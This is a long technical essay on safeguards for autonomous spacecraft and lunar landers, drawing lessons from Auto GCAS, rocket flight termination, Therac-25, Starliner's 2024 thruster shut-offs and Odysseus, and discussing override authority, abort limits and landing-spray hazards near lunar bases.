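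That aircraft did have a system that warned the pilot of approaching ground but did not take control. It relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height with a radio beam from the aircraft's belly and does not work at extreme angles. According to the investigators' reconstruction, the aircraft was outside the altimeter's working range until impact, so the system would have given the pilot no warning. A spacecraft's safety sensors could have the same weakness if they work only when the vehicle points at the station, because a faulty vehicle may be spinning.

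Auto GCAS might not have saved the Michigan pilot either. His GPS receiver was not tracking any satellites, and he had been trying to realign his inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion and orientation. AFRL says Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, and the system's rules stop it from acting when supporting equipment has failed. The loss of navigation that helped disorient the pilot could therefore have disabled the safeguard too.

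A similar accident killed a Taiwanese F-16V pilot in January 2026. His navigation system malfunctioned, and he became disoriented in cloud after losing sight of the lead aircraft. Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash* reports that government investigators thought Auto GCAS would not have directly addressed the navigation failure, but that they still urged the air force to introduce it sooner. The Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force planned to start fitting the system that summer and finish before the end of 2028.

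Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions between aircraft, which AFRL says cause about 24% of F-16 losses. A combined system for avoiding both ground and mid-air collisions passed flight tests in 2017, but around 2021 AFRL was still looking for a suitable data link to let the aircraft share their positions.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions, says the F-16 has had no crashes of this kind since it received Auto GCAS. The Michigan crash was of this kind, so the claim can't be true of all F-16s. It may be true of those fitted with the system, but the project gives no list of losses to support it.

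### From fighters to spacecraft

The continuous check on whether an escape is still possible transfers well to spacecraft, and some of the filters tested in simulation already use it. A simple, fixed recovery also helps because engineers can verify it before the flight.

Choosing an escape is harder in orbit than in a fighter, which can always pull up. The best direction away from a station depends on where the spacecraft is, and a push in the wrong direction may bring it back an orbit later. Slower aircraft are a closer comparison. The FAA VAIL Project says that these aircraft can't climb as steeply as a fighter, so they need at least three possible recoveries: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. A spacecraft could similarly choose from a few escapes that engineers had checked beforehand.

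The terrain map approach only partly applies to spacecraft because, unlike mountains, a station's solar panels turn and other ships arrive and leave. Engineers still know the station's shape well and can update the map before each approach. They may know much less about a dead satellite that is tumbling or has lost a panel.

The order of the rules should change for an uncrewed spacecraft. If Auto GCAS disengages because its data are bad, the pilot is still flying, but a spacecraft whose safety computer disengages may have only its main controller left, possibly using the same bad data. Near a station, the safety computer therefore needs an escape manoeuvre that works with very little information. It can also act earlier than Auto GCAS, because a false abort usually wastes fuel and a day rather than interrupting a pilot in combat.

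A new spacecraft can't build up as much service experience as the system on the F-16. According to Lockheed Martin, more than 600 F-16s carry it. If each flew 200 hours a year, they would add 120,000 flight hours annually, while the International Space Station receives about a dozen visits a year.

### Autonomous flight termination on rockets

A rocket that leaves its planned path can carry hundreds of tonnes of fuel towards a town. Traditionally, radar stations track the rocket, and a safety officer on the ground sends a signal to destroy it if necessary. People typically take 3 to 5 seconds to react, according to *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* (Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024). With an autonomous system, a computer on the rocket decides instead.

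The system has its own position sensors, processor and batteries, so it can work even if the rocket's main electronics fail. Before launch, engineers load mission rules for that rocket, launch pad and orbit. A typical rule sets a boundary for the point where the rocket would hit the ground if its engines stopped immediately. If that point crosses the boundary, the system sends a termination command, which sets off explosives or cuts the thrust, depending on the rocket.

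Ramírez and colleagues work for the Spanish company Sener, which is developing a demonstrator. Their paper is therefore evidence of how engineers design these units but not of how well they perform in service. The design includes several protections against both false and missed commands:

- One arming switch connects the power needed to send the termination command. Another lets the rule-checking software run, so engineers can check that it is behaving properly before they connect the power.
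- A loss of power triggers termination, unless a second unit is working. This is the reverse of a typical thruster valve, which stays shut without power.
- If a unit loses all valid position data, it starts a countdown, unless the second unit is healthy. In launch safety, the length of such a countdown normally depends on how soon an untracked rocket could endanger people.
- Engineers can block termination just after lift-off, when an explosion could destroy the launch pad. The system also stops issuing commands permanently once its job is over.

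The design is also open to common-cause failures. The unit can accept position data from the rocket's own navigation system as well as its own sensors. This helps if one of its sensors fails, but it also means an error in the rocket's navigation system can reach the safeguard. Engineers prepare a configuration file containing the rules for each flight, and a mistake in that file could affect both units.

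### Starship's first integrated flight

SpaceX first flew the complete Starship rocket on 20 April 2023, from Texas. The rocket deviated from its expected path, and its autonomous safety system issued a destruct command. FAA (2023), a letter from the US Federal Aviation Administration to SpaceX, states that Starship broke up "after an unexpected delay" following the system's activation.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that the system took nearly a minute to blow up the vehicle. Fortune (2023) places the delay before the command, but the FAA's letter, which is the better source, places it afterwards. On that account, the sensors, processor and rules worked, but the physical means of destroying the rocket acted more slowly than planned.

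SpaceX's accident report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. The company also said it had improved the system's reliability, SpaceNews reported. Neither the FAA's letter nor that statement explains why the break-up took so long, for example whether the explosives were too weak or in the wrong place.

A similar delay near a station could make a correct decision useless. A vehicle 50 metres from the hull and approaching at 1 metre per second would hit it in 50 seconds. Designers therefore have to test the whole sequence from the sensor reading to the change in motion. Controllers on the ground started the European cargo ship's 2008 demonstration, so it tested only the physical response. Starship's flight tested automatic detection and exposed a weakness in the physical response. A safety computer could also measure the vehicle's acceleration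 after ordering an escape, and switch to other thrusters if the first ones don't work.

Separate sensors, batteries and stored rules transfer well to a docking vehicle. The countdown after a loss of position data does too, because a vehicle with no reliable position can wait safely only while its unpowered path stays clear of the station.

Breaking up a rocket over an empty ocean makes it less dangerous to people on the ground, but breaking up a spacecraft near a station would turn one object into thousands, many of them too small to track yet large enough to puncture a hull. Cutting the thrust is a better model, but it helps only if the vehicle's unpowered path misses the station. Escaping a collision therefore requires keeping more of the vehicle working than terminating a rocket flight does.

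### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six known patients, at least three of whom died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account of the accidents in 1993.

The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. For X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which converted part of the beam's energy into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger was that the machine would fire the stronger beam without the target in its path.

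An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented it from firing in a dangerous arrangement. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, reusing parts of the earlier machines' programs. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL largely ignored software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

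Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses in 1986 after an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but parts of the machine were still set for the wrong one. The first patient received roughly 100 times the intended dose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them they had to type quickly.

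The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, new students using that machine had been blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about the Texas accidents, a physicist there found that the students' unusual typing was triggering the error. The hardware had prevented any overdose, so for years the fault had seemed like a minor electrical problem. AECL reused the apparently safe software in the Therac-25 but removed the hardware that had prevented overdoses.

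A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter read zero, which happened on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire without the target in place. Correcting the Texas fault would not have prevented this accident, but an independent circuit that checked the turntable's position could have prevented the overdoses from both faults. AECL eventually added hardware protection, including a way to shut off the beam independently of the software.

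### From the radiation machine to spacecraft

Switching off a hospital machine's beam is almost always safe and causes only a delay, but a spacecraft often has no equally safe way to stop. The machine's dangerous conditions are also easy to define, since the turntable has only a few positions and a switch can detect each one. Position and speed near a station vary continuously, so a simple circuit can't determine whether most approaches are safe. But some conditions in orbit are as simple as a turntable's position, such as whether the docking latches are closed. A circuit that checked the latches could have blocked Nauka's thrusters in 2021.

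Frequent use did not protect the Therac-25's patients. The machine in Tyler had treated more than 500 people over two years before the first accident there. Rare combinations of timing and typing could remain hidden through all of those treatments, and they could also remain hidden through a spacecraft's far fewer approaches.

The masked fault is the closest parallel to a learned controller. If a safety filter corrects a controller's bad commands on every flight, the flights look successful, and the company may conclude it can relax the filter or fly a new vehicle without it. Engineers should therefore record each intervention and investigate it as a possible fault in the controller. Auto GCAS already has to record data whenever it takes over. The Therac-20's blown fuses were similar evidence of a fault, but nobody recognised it until patients had died on the newer machine.

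## When can a fixed limit make matters worse, and who may override it?

A fixed limit makes matters worse when the response it triggers is more dangerous than the condition that set it off. Engineers choose the limit and the response before the flight, with certain failures in mind, but the vehicle may fail in some other way. This happened to Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board.

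### Starliner's approach in June 2024

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 on its first flight with a crew, NASA's Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. During its approach to the station the next day, its software shut off five of its 28 small steering thrusters. The software stops using any thruster whose performance falls short of what is expected. Starliner lost full control of its motion, meaning movement in three directions and rotation about three axes, because of the shut-offs, according to a key finding of NASA's February 2026 investigation report (SpaceQ, 2026). The capsule could no longer move forward, towards the station, and had poor control of its pitch and yaw, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026).

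The thrusters really were weak, probably because heat had turned some of the liquid oxidiser to vapour and made a Teflon part in the valves bulge into the flow. According to New Space Economy, a website that summarises the report, the software stops using weak thrusters because unburnt propellant can collect in them and detonate. One of the five never recovered, and its chamber pressure stayed below a tenth of normal.

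Such a rule is flawed because it applies to each thruster separately. Suppose four thrusters push in the same direction and heat reduces each to 60% of its normal thrust. Together they still provide as much thrust as 2.4 healthy ones, but a rule that removes any thruster below 70% leaves none. If only some thrusters are removed, the rest may have to fire more often, and the investigators list the demand for firings among the probable causes of the fault.

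The crew flew Starliner by hand while controllers fired the five disabled thrusters one at a time. This restored four of them, and Starliner docked. The investigators found that backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the thruster problems worse, with a "higher risk to loss of life" for the two astronauts. Retreat is usually the safe response near a station, but here it was probably more dangerous than docking.

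In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that controllers and crew had "appropriately challenged" the flight rules, the written conditions for continuing or breaking off an approach. He also warned that the outcome could have been very different if the thrusters had not recovered. The investigators' judgement seems right for the people in the capsule. But flight rules also protect the people on the station, who would have been in danger if the capsule had lost control again just short of the port.

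NASA later kept the astronauts on the station and brought Starliner home empty. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that, for that flight, controllers disabled the software that would have turned off faulty thrusters. Two thrusters ran hotter than expected during the deorbit burn, the firing that brings a capsule out of orbit, but kept working. NASA's programme manager, Steve Stich, did not immediately know whether the software would have shut them off, so the flight doesn't prove that disabling it helped. The reasoning was still sound, because a capsule that loses control halfway through that burn may have no safe way to stop and try again.

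### The margins people thought they had

Whether an override is wise depends on how much can still go wrong afterwards. NASA required Starliner to be able to complete its deorbit burn after any two failures, but the investigators found that it could not. The flaw dated from early in the design, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch. The people who handled the approach in June could therefore have taken it into account, but they misjudged how likely the dangerous failures were.

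Engineers found the flaw while studying a leak of helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters. The flaw was dangerous only if two helium manifolds (sets of pipes) in neighbouring thruster housings were lost. Stich calls this "a pretty diabolical case" in FLYING's *Boeing, NASA Take Calculated Risk with Upcoming Starliner Launch*. Payload reported that engineers devised a way to return on four control thrusters instead of eight, and Wilmore and Williams tried it in a simulator. According to New Space Economy, the programme then accepted a variance, a formal exception that let Starliner fly with protection against one failure.

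That exception made sense if helium leaks were rare and unrelated. SpaceNews reported that officials at a briefing on 24 May blamed the known leak on a single defective seal and called it an isolated problem. During the mission, seven of the service module's eight manifolds leaked. The most probable cause was oxidiser damage to the seal material, a weakness the seals shared. The plan to return on four thrusters also relied on the same kind of thrusters that had shut off during the approach.

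The thrusters' record was also misleading. Some had shut off on both earlier uncrewed flights, and New Space Economy says that engineers attributed this to faulty sensors. The capsule recorded chamber pressure too slowly to capture firings as short as five thousandths of a second, which left gaps in the evidence. Tests before the first flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without resolving it, and the investigators concluded that doing so had misrepresented its seriousness.

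On 6 June, controllers were deciding whether to continue with a vehicle in which a single cause could disable several thrusters and another could damage most of the helium system, and they decided well given what they knew.

### The switch on Odysseus

Controllers could restore Starliner's thrusters because the shut-off was in software that accepted their commands. Odysseus, an uncrewed lunar lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines, had a limit that nobody could lift after launch.

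The lander carried laser rangefinders to measure its height above the Moon. Because the lasers could injure people's eyes, a physical switch kept them off while technicians worked nearby. Nobody moved the switch before the launch in February 2024, and controllers could not move it by radio. The company discovered the mistake when the lander was in lunar orbit, shortly before the landing.

Engineers delayed Odysseus's landing by one orbit and changed the software to use an experimental NASA laser sensor already on board. They missed a data setting, so the navigation program never used the sensor's readings. The lander came down faster than planned and tipped over, though it still sent back data.

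The switch was a good inhibit on the ground, but it stayed in place after the danger had passed. A radio command to bypass it would have saved the rangefinders, but would also have created a new way to fire the lasers near technicians. A second switch that closed when the lander separated from its rocket would have been better, because it would have prevented the lasers from firing on the ground and enabled them in flight without anyone having to remember a step. A test that fired the lasers in the exact launch configuration would also have exposed the mistake.

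### Missed dangers and false aborts

A limit can also trip when nothing is wrong. The Space Review reported that in August 2024 a limit check on a Cygnus cargo ship disrupted an engine burn, although the ship still reached the station on schedule. A wider limit causes fewer false trips but misses more real faults.

Suppose that a safety computer measures how far a vehicle is from the centre of its corridor, with a typical error of 1 metre (one standard deviation of a bell curve). A healthy vehicle is on the centre line and a faulty one is 5 metres to one side. The computer makes one decisive check and aborts if the reading exceeds the limit. Of 100,000 approaches, 1,000 have a real fault, and every fault that the computer misses ends in an accident. The last two columns differ only in how often an abort itself goes wrong:

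| Limit | False aborts | Missed faults | Accidents if 1 abort in 10,000 goes wrong | Accidents if 1 abort in 100 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 4,500 | 1 | 2 | 56 |
| 3 metres | 267 | 23 | 23 | 35 |
| 4 metres | 6 | 159 | 159 | 167 |

When aborts are nearly harmless, the 2-metre limit is clearly best, even though more than four out of five aborts are false. When one abort in a hundred goes wrong, the 2-metre limit causes more accidents than the 3-metre limit. Engineers therefore can't choose a limit without knowing how dangerous an abort is, and that danger can change during a flight. An abort by Starliner would have been fairly safe with all its thrusters working, but became risky once five had shut off.

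Repeated checks make false aborts more common. A computer that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, and with the 3-metre limit about 97 of them would be false alarms. Designers can require three bad readings in a row, which delays the response by only a fifth of a second. If the errors are independent, a false abort then happens about once in 1,400 hours. But a dirty reflector or a wrong stored value gives the same bad reading every time, so requiring three in a row doesn't filter out the error.

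### When no command satisfies every limit

Sometimes no command keeps a vehicle within all of its safety filter's limits. The vehicle in the earlier example can brake at up to 0.01 metres per second squared. At 120 metres from a keep-out zone, it may approach at up to 1.55 metres per second. Suppose it is approaching at 1.5 metres per second when a better measurement shows that the zone is only 100 metres away, where the limit is 1.41. To get back within the limit at the required rate (with $\alpha$ at 0.1 per second, as before), it would have to brake at about 0.019 metres per second squared, nearly twice what its thrusters can do.

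The filter's optimisation program then has no solution, and unless its designers have planned for this, the thrusters may get no new command or repeat an old one. Either would be worse than the obvious response of braking as hard as possible. Under full braking the vehicle needs 112.5 metres to stop, so it enters the zone by 12.5 metres, but it would go straight through if the filter sent no command.

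Many designs avoid this by letting the program break a limit at a price. Sportelli, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, use this method in a simulated contest, where one spacecraft chases a second while avoiding a third that guards it. Their controller plans several steps ahead and repeats the plan at every update. For each predicted position $x_i$, the limit around the guard is

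$$g(x_i) + s_i \ge 0, \qquad s_i \ge 0,$$

where $g$ is positive outside the keep-out zone and negative inside it. The slack variable $s_i$ makes up the shortfall when the position is inside. The program adds $\lambda s_i^2$ to the cost it is trying to minimise, so a larger weight $\lambda$ makes intrusions more expensive. The limits on thrust have no slack, because no penalty can make a thruster push harder than it can.

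Sportelli and colleagues intend the penalty to discourage intrusions unless they are necessary, but squaring the slack makes small ones very cheap. Suppose that each metre inside the zone saves the controller $c$ in other costs, such as fuel or time. The total change in cost is $\lambda s^2 - cs$, which is lowest at

$$s = \frac{c}{2\lambda}.$$

With $c$ at 10 and $\lambda$ at 1, the optimal path goes 5 metres into the zone even though a path outside exists. Raising $\lambda$ to 1,000 reduces the intrusion to 5 millimetres, but no finite $\lambda$ reduces it to zero. A penalty proportional to $s$ works better here, because the vehicle stays out whenever the penalty for a metre of intrusion is greater than what that metre can save.

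Sportelli and colleagues report that their controller, which won the contest's final phase, performed better than versions with fixed settings. A data-driven layer adjusts the controller's settings during the flight, including its safety penalties and target separation. That may suit a contest in which the opponent keeps changing course, but near a crewed station, a program could use it to reduce the penalty for breaking its own limits.

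A soft limit in effect lets the program override the limit without outside authorisation. This is acceptable inside the main controller, where it prevents the program from freezing. The safety computer outside the main controller instead needs a fixed order in which limits give way and a fixed last resort, such as full braking or the least dangerous escape. Engineers should set that order before the flight and ensure that the main controller cannot change it.

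### For and against overrides

The case against overrides is that people under pressure will use them. NASA admitted that its wish for two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions on Starliner. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme's planned launch date was no more than six months away. Some people investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe to bring the crew home, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Once people can waive a limit, they consider whether missing it matters this time instead of whether the vehicle meets it, and a safe return then makes the next waiver easier to get.

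The case for overrides is that nobody can write limits for every failure. If Starliner's shut-off had been a circuit that no command could reverse, the crew would have been near the station in a capsule that could not move forward, and retreating might have disabled more thrusters.

Starliner's history supports both arguments, but the waivers that turned out badly were the ones NASA had more time to consider. It had years to resolve the overheating and at least a few days to think about the deorbit flaw, and it misjudged the risk both times. Controllers had far less time during the approach and made the right decision. One flight can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a stake in the outcome can distort a decision more than a lack of time does.

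The need for an override also depends on whether the vehicle has somewhere safe to go. A cargo ship that is outside its corridor but can still back away doesn't need one, because obeying the limit only uses some fuel and delays the ship by a day. People need an override when holding, retreating and continuing are all dangerous, and the limit blocks the least dangerous of them.

### An override held by people who do not fly the vehicle

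One compromise is to give the power to waive a limit to a separate team that neither flies the vehicle nor is responsible for its schedule, and to record every waiver. Starliner is a fair test of this idea.

The arrangement would have helped most before launch, when an outsider would have had time to ask why thrusters had shut off on two flights in a row. But NASA was already separate from Boeing and could have refused the variances. It approved them anyway, because it also wanted the capsule to succeed. The team would need to have no stake in the programme's success, and working for a different employer does not guarantee that.

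During Starliner's approach, a separate team could easily have been too slow. Its members would have needed to be in the control room, with the same data and practice as the controllers. They would also have needed a rule for what happened if they did not answer in time. The natural default is to keep the limit in force, but for Starliner that would have meant leaving the thrusters off.

The way controllers recovered the thrusters suggests a better division of authority. Briefly firing one disabled thruster is a small step that shows whether the thruster can be trusted before the vehicle depends on it. The flight team could keep authority over such steps. Continuing to the port with less protection than the rules require is a much larger decision, and a second party should have to agree to it. That party should include someone who speaks for the station, because its crew would share the risk.

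Someone must also have final authority. The investigators found that overlapping roles among NASA's crew programme, its station programme and Boeing left it unclear who was in charge. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that formally declaring a mishap after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority over the crew's return. Giving another team a veto would have added to the confusion unless the rules had also specified whose decision was final.

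A log does little good unless somebody has to act on it. Starliner's thruster shut-offs in 2019 and 2022 were recorded, but investigations often stopped at the direct cause or accepted the problem as unexplained. NASA did not classify the 2024 flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026, 20 months after the docking. A stronger rule would ground the vehicle after every override until people outside the programme had explained why the limit tripped. That would also discourage unnecessary overrides, but it might make a flight team hesitate over a necessary one.

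## What changes around a lunar outpost?

The approach rules for the International Space Station rely on ships being able to hold their position using little fuel and on operators accepting the station's authority. A lander heading for a lunar base can wait for permission only before it starts its descent, and under space law no base can order a rival's lander to stay away. The lander's engine can also damage the base even if the flight goes perfectly.

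### Plans as of November 2026

In March 2026 NASA announced a plan to build a base on the Moon in three phases. It also paused Gateway, a small station it had planned to put in lunar orbit. The agency's administrator said the pause did not rule out returning to Gateway later, according to *NASA's lunar Gateway space station is out. Moon bases are in*. By August, the Space.com article *NASA's canceled lunar space station tech* described the station as cancelled. Rules like those in Earth orbit would have suited Gateway, but most traffic will now go to the surface.

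FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?* (2026) gives NASA's targets as 21 landings by 2029, another 24 by 2032 and 26 after that. The average cargo per landing would rise from about 190 kilograms in the first phase to nearly 6 tonnes in the third, so later landers will probably be much heavier. In November NASA selected eight companies that may compete for future deliveries, under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026) gives 2032 as the target for a base that astronauts can use.

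NASA is working with SpaceX and Blue Origin to land crews on the Moon, and aims for a first landing in 2028 (NASA, 2026). Astronauts will still have to dock their Orion capsule with a lander, which NASA plans to rehearse in Earth orbit in 2027. China, with Russia as its main partner, intends to start building its own base by 2030 and finish by 2035, according to Geo News' *NASA drops Moon Gateway plan* (2026). All of these dates are targets, which lunar programmes often miss.

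Some of the landers may use machine learning. Firefly Aerospace, one of the eight companies, says it is using AI software for "advanced autonomous guidance and descent operations". Firefly does not explain in its press release whether a learned controller would command the engines or the software would only interpret images, which would be a much smaller step.

### The last moment for each safeguard

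A lander hovering above the Moon uses 1.62 metres per second of speed change every second. In about two seconds, it uses as much as a ship waiting 250 metres below the space station uses in an hour. With a reserve of 100 metres per second, the lander could hover for about a minute.

A lander uses far less propellant waiting in orbit than it would during powered descent. The new landers will fly their own routes, but an Apollo-style descent shows when a lander runs out of options. The lander starts in a circular orbit 100 kilometres up. A small burn slows it by about 19 metres per second, which lowers the other side of the orbit to 15 kilometres, and the lander coasts down to that point in 57 minutes. It arrives at about 1.7 kilometres per second and starts its main engine, which has to remove nearly all of that speed in roughly 12 minutes.

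If the engine stays off, the lander passes the low point of its orbit and climbs again. A polar orbit brings it back over the south pole each time, so it can try again just under two hours later. Refusing permission at this point therefore doesn't depend on any system on the lander working. That protection lasts only about eight seconds once the engine starts, if the lander brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After that, shutting the engine off would leave the lander on a path that hits the ground.

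| Time before touchdown | What the lander is doing | Last chance to |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 minutes | Circling at 100 km | Wait in a stable orbit |
| 12 minutes | Passing 15 km, with its engine about to start | Refuse permission by leaving the engine off |
| 6 to 7 minutes | Braking | Return a one-way cargo lander to orbit |
| 1 to 2 minutes | Making its final approach | Move the landing point by a kilometre |
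| A few seconds | Descending the last few metres | Send a crewed lander back to orbit |

The third row assumes that a cargo lander carries little more propellant than it needs for a descent of 2,000 metres per second. Once it has used half, it can't regain the speed it has lost. In practice the limit comes earlier, because the lander has to turn round while it is falling. A crewed lander carries the propellant for its trip home, so it can abort much later.

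A cargo lander that can no longer reach orbit can still land somewhere else. To move its landing point sideways by a distance $D$ in time $t$, it speeds up for half the time and slows down for the other half, which requires an acceleration of

$$a = \frac{4D}{t^2}.$$

A lander that has to move 1 kilometre with 100 seconds left needs an acceleration of 0.4 metres per second squared and 40 metres per second of delta-v. With 30 seconds left, it needs 4.4 metres per second squared, almost three times the Moon's gravity, which few landers could achieve.

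The authorisation gate should therefore come just before the main engine starts, and the authorisation should expire if the lander misses that moment. After that, any single party should still be able to stop the approach, though the way to stop changes every few minutes, from returning to orbit, to landing elsewhere, to landing straight ahead.

The lander's route also affects the risk to a base. The point where the lander would crash if it lost power starts far beyond the landing site and moves back along the flight path as the lander brakes. A base under the path beyond the site would therefore be in danger for a short time on every flight. Flying to one side of the base avoids this. In the NASA study *Lunar Landing and Operations Policy Analysis*, Swiney and Hernandez (2022) similarly advise choosing descent paths that keep such impact points away from other operators' activities.

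### Signal delay and independent navigation

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between the Earth and the Moon, so controllers see what a lander is doing 1.3 seconds late, and their commands take another 1.3 seconds to reach it. Adding 3 to 5 seconds for a person to react gives a response time of about 6 to 8 seconds. That is fast enough for an abort in the first minutes of braking but too slow near the ground, where a lander sinking at 5 metres per second would drop 30 to 40 metres in that time. Understanding an unfamiliar fault can take people minutes, which is a bigger problem than the signal delay.

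A crew at the base would have almost no signal delay, but the base will usually be uncrewed during the first phase. Automatic equipment there could track the lander and send an abort command. Otherwise, a safety computer on the lander would have to do this.

That computer would be harder to keep separate than the one on Europe's cargo ship, which had its own thrusters. A 10-tonne lander weighs about 16 kilonewtons on the Moon, so a second set of thrusters able to hold it up would amount to a second landing engine. In most designs, the safety computer would have to share the main engine, and an engine failure would leave neither computer able to hold the lander up.

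Separate navigation is more achievable, because a safety computer that only has to keep the lander a kilometre or two from a base doesn't need to find the exact landing spot. It could use several sources:

- **Its own motion sensors.** An error of a thousandth of a metre per second squared grows to about 260 metres over a 12-minute descent. That is tolerable for a limit measured in kilometres, provided that the computer started with a good position.
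- **A radar or laser that measures height and speed.** This works without a map, but it doesn't show where the base is. It also has to be switched on, as the Odysseus landing showed.
- **Cameras that match craters to a stored map.** These can be very accurate, but the low Sun at the south pole casts long shadows. If the main computer uses the same map, an error in it will mislead both.
- **A radio beacon at the base.** This would measure the distance that matters most, using equipment that is not on the lander.
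- **Navigation satellites.** In March 2025 a receiver on Firefly's Blue Ghost lander used GPS and its European counterpart, Galileo, on the Moon. The signals are faint and all come from roughly the direction of the Earth, which limits their accuracy.

If the main computer relies on cameras, a beacon and motion sensors together look like the best choice for the safety computer. Some of the necessary equipment may arrive early. NASA's first Moon Base mission is due to carry a laser reflector to help orbiting spacecraft work out their positions, according to FOX Weather's *NASA shifts from visiting the moon to building on it* (2026). NASA has also ordered flights to test navigation between the Earth and the Moon.

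### Soil thrown by the exhaust

A lander's engine blows dust, sand and stones outwards. The Moon has no air to slow them down, so they keep their speed until they hit something. A stone that leaves the ground at 150 metres per second, 3 degrees above the horizontal, travels about 1.5 kilometres. The finest grains go much faster. Swiney and Hernandez report predictions of up to 2 kilometres per second, which is faster than a spacecraft in low lunar orbit, although estimates differ between studies by as much as 900 metres per second.

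The best physical evidence of damage from landing spray comes from November 1969, when Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon for two and a half years. The astronauts cut off several parts and brought them back to Earth. A later study of the damage, which *The Cost of Lunar Landing Pads* (2022) cites, found roughly 100 small pits per square centimetre on surfaces that had faced the landing. It also concluded that Surveyor had caught only the edge of the spray and that a direct hit would have done far more damage. This proves that the hazard is real, but damage to one spacecraft at one distance isn't enough to establish a safe distance.

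Film of the Apollo landings suggests that stones between 1 and 10 centimetres across could have travelled up to 1.5 kilometres. In 2011 NASA therefore recommended that nobody land within 2 kilometres of an Apollo lander. It deliberately excluded smaller particles, which travel further, when setting that distance. Since 2020 NASA has put its recommendations for historic sites into its contracts.

Swiney and Hernandez also quote estimates for a 10-tonne lander and an unprotected base covering 1 square kilometre. A landing 1 kilometre away might cause as many as eight hits on the base, each with about 23.5 joules of energy, which is what a grain 2 millimetres across carries at 2 kilometres per second. The chance of a hit falls to 37% at 5 kilometres and 10% at 10 kilometres. If all 26 landings of NASA's third phase took place 10 kilometres away, each with an independent 10% chance of a hit,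 the base would still have a 94% chance of being hit at least once. The crewed landers will also weigh far more than 10 tonnes.

No distance removes the risk completely, so Swiney and Hernandez recommend choosing a distance at which the total energy arriving stays below a limit, then adding the lander's possible landing error. A lander that needs 2 kilometres of clearance and can miss its target by 100 metres should aim at least 2.1 kilometres away. The base has room for this, since NASA expects it to spread over hundreds of square miles, but cargo that lands further away must be driven further. Some of the most useful areas, such as the ridge near Shackleton crater where NASA plans to send its first Moon Base mission, are much smaller.

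Engineers could shorten the distance with a berm, a bank of soil around the landing site. *ISRU Implications for Lunar and Martian Plume Effects* (2021) argues that a berm could block most of the spray, because the spray leaves at such low angles. But *Lunar Dust Particles Blown By Lander Engine Exhaust* (2021) simulated a berm 2 metres high, 30 metres from the lander, and found that particles still reached an outpost 1 kilometre away. That berm blocks only particles that leave at less than about 4 degrees, while the simulation had grains of every size leaving at more than 10. At the same distance from the lander, a berm would have to be over 5 metres high to block particles leaving at 10 degrees. The simulation could not estimate what share of the soil got past, so a low berm may still be worth building.

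Berms also fail if the exhaust digs a hole, because the sides of the hole send stones upwards and over the berm. A hard landing pad prevents the hole from forming, but a pad that breaks up could throw out flat pieces that fly more easily than natural rocks. The safest design therefore has both a pad and a berm. The first few landers will have neither, because the machines that build them have to land first.

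These estimates date from 2022 or earlier. Cameras on Blue Ghost have since filmed its exhaust disturbing the soil, and similar cameras are due to fly on the first Moon Base mission, so the recommended distances may change.

A lander's exhaust gives the authorisation gate a purpose it doesn't have in orbit. A safety computer that looks for faults would find nothing wrong with a healthy lander heading for a site 500 metres from a habitat, so somebody has to check the site before the descent and confirm that astronauts are under cover and delicate equipment is shielded. A late abort may make matters worse, because full thrust close to the ground throws up more soil.

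### Safety zones under the Artemis Accords

The nearest thing to a keep-out zone on the Moon is the "safety zone" in NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles that countries can sign. A safety zone is the area in which an operator's normal activities, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference. A country that declares one should tell the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General, justify its size scientifically, and end it when the activity ends. Other signatories promise to give notice and coordinate before operating inside it.

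Signatories of the Artemis Accords do not promise to stay out of each other's safety zones. The Outer Space Treaty guarantees free access to all areas of the Moon, and the Accords repeat that principle. Swiney and Hernandez therefore insist that safety zones "are not exclusion zones". They also consider the space station's keep-out sphere a poor model, because it binds only NASA's own contractors. A base's operator can ask a lander's operator to consult it first, but if they disagree, the lander may still come.

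The Accords set no standard size for the zones either. Swiney and Hernandez decline to recommend one, since a 2-kilometre rule for every activity would have no technical basis and could look like a land grab. This is reasonable as diplomacy, but a flight computer cannot apply a limit without a number. *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies* reports that signatories are still struggling to define the zones.

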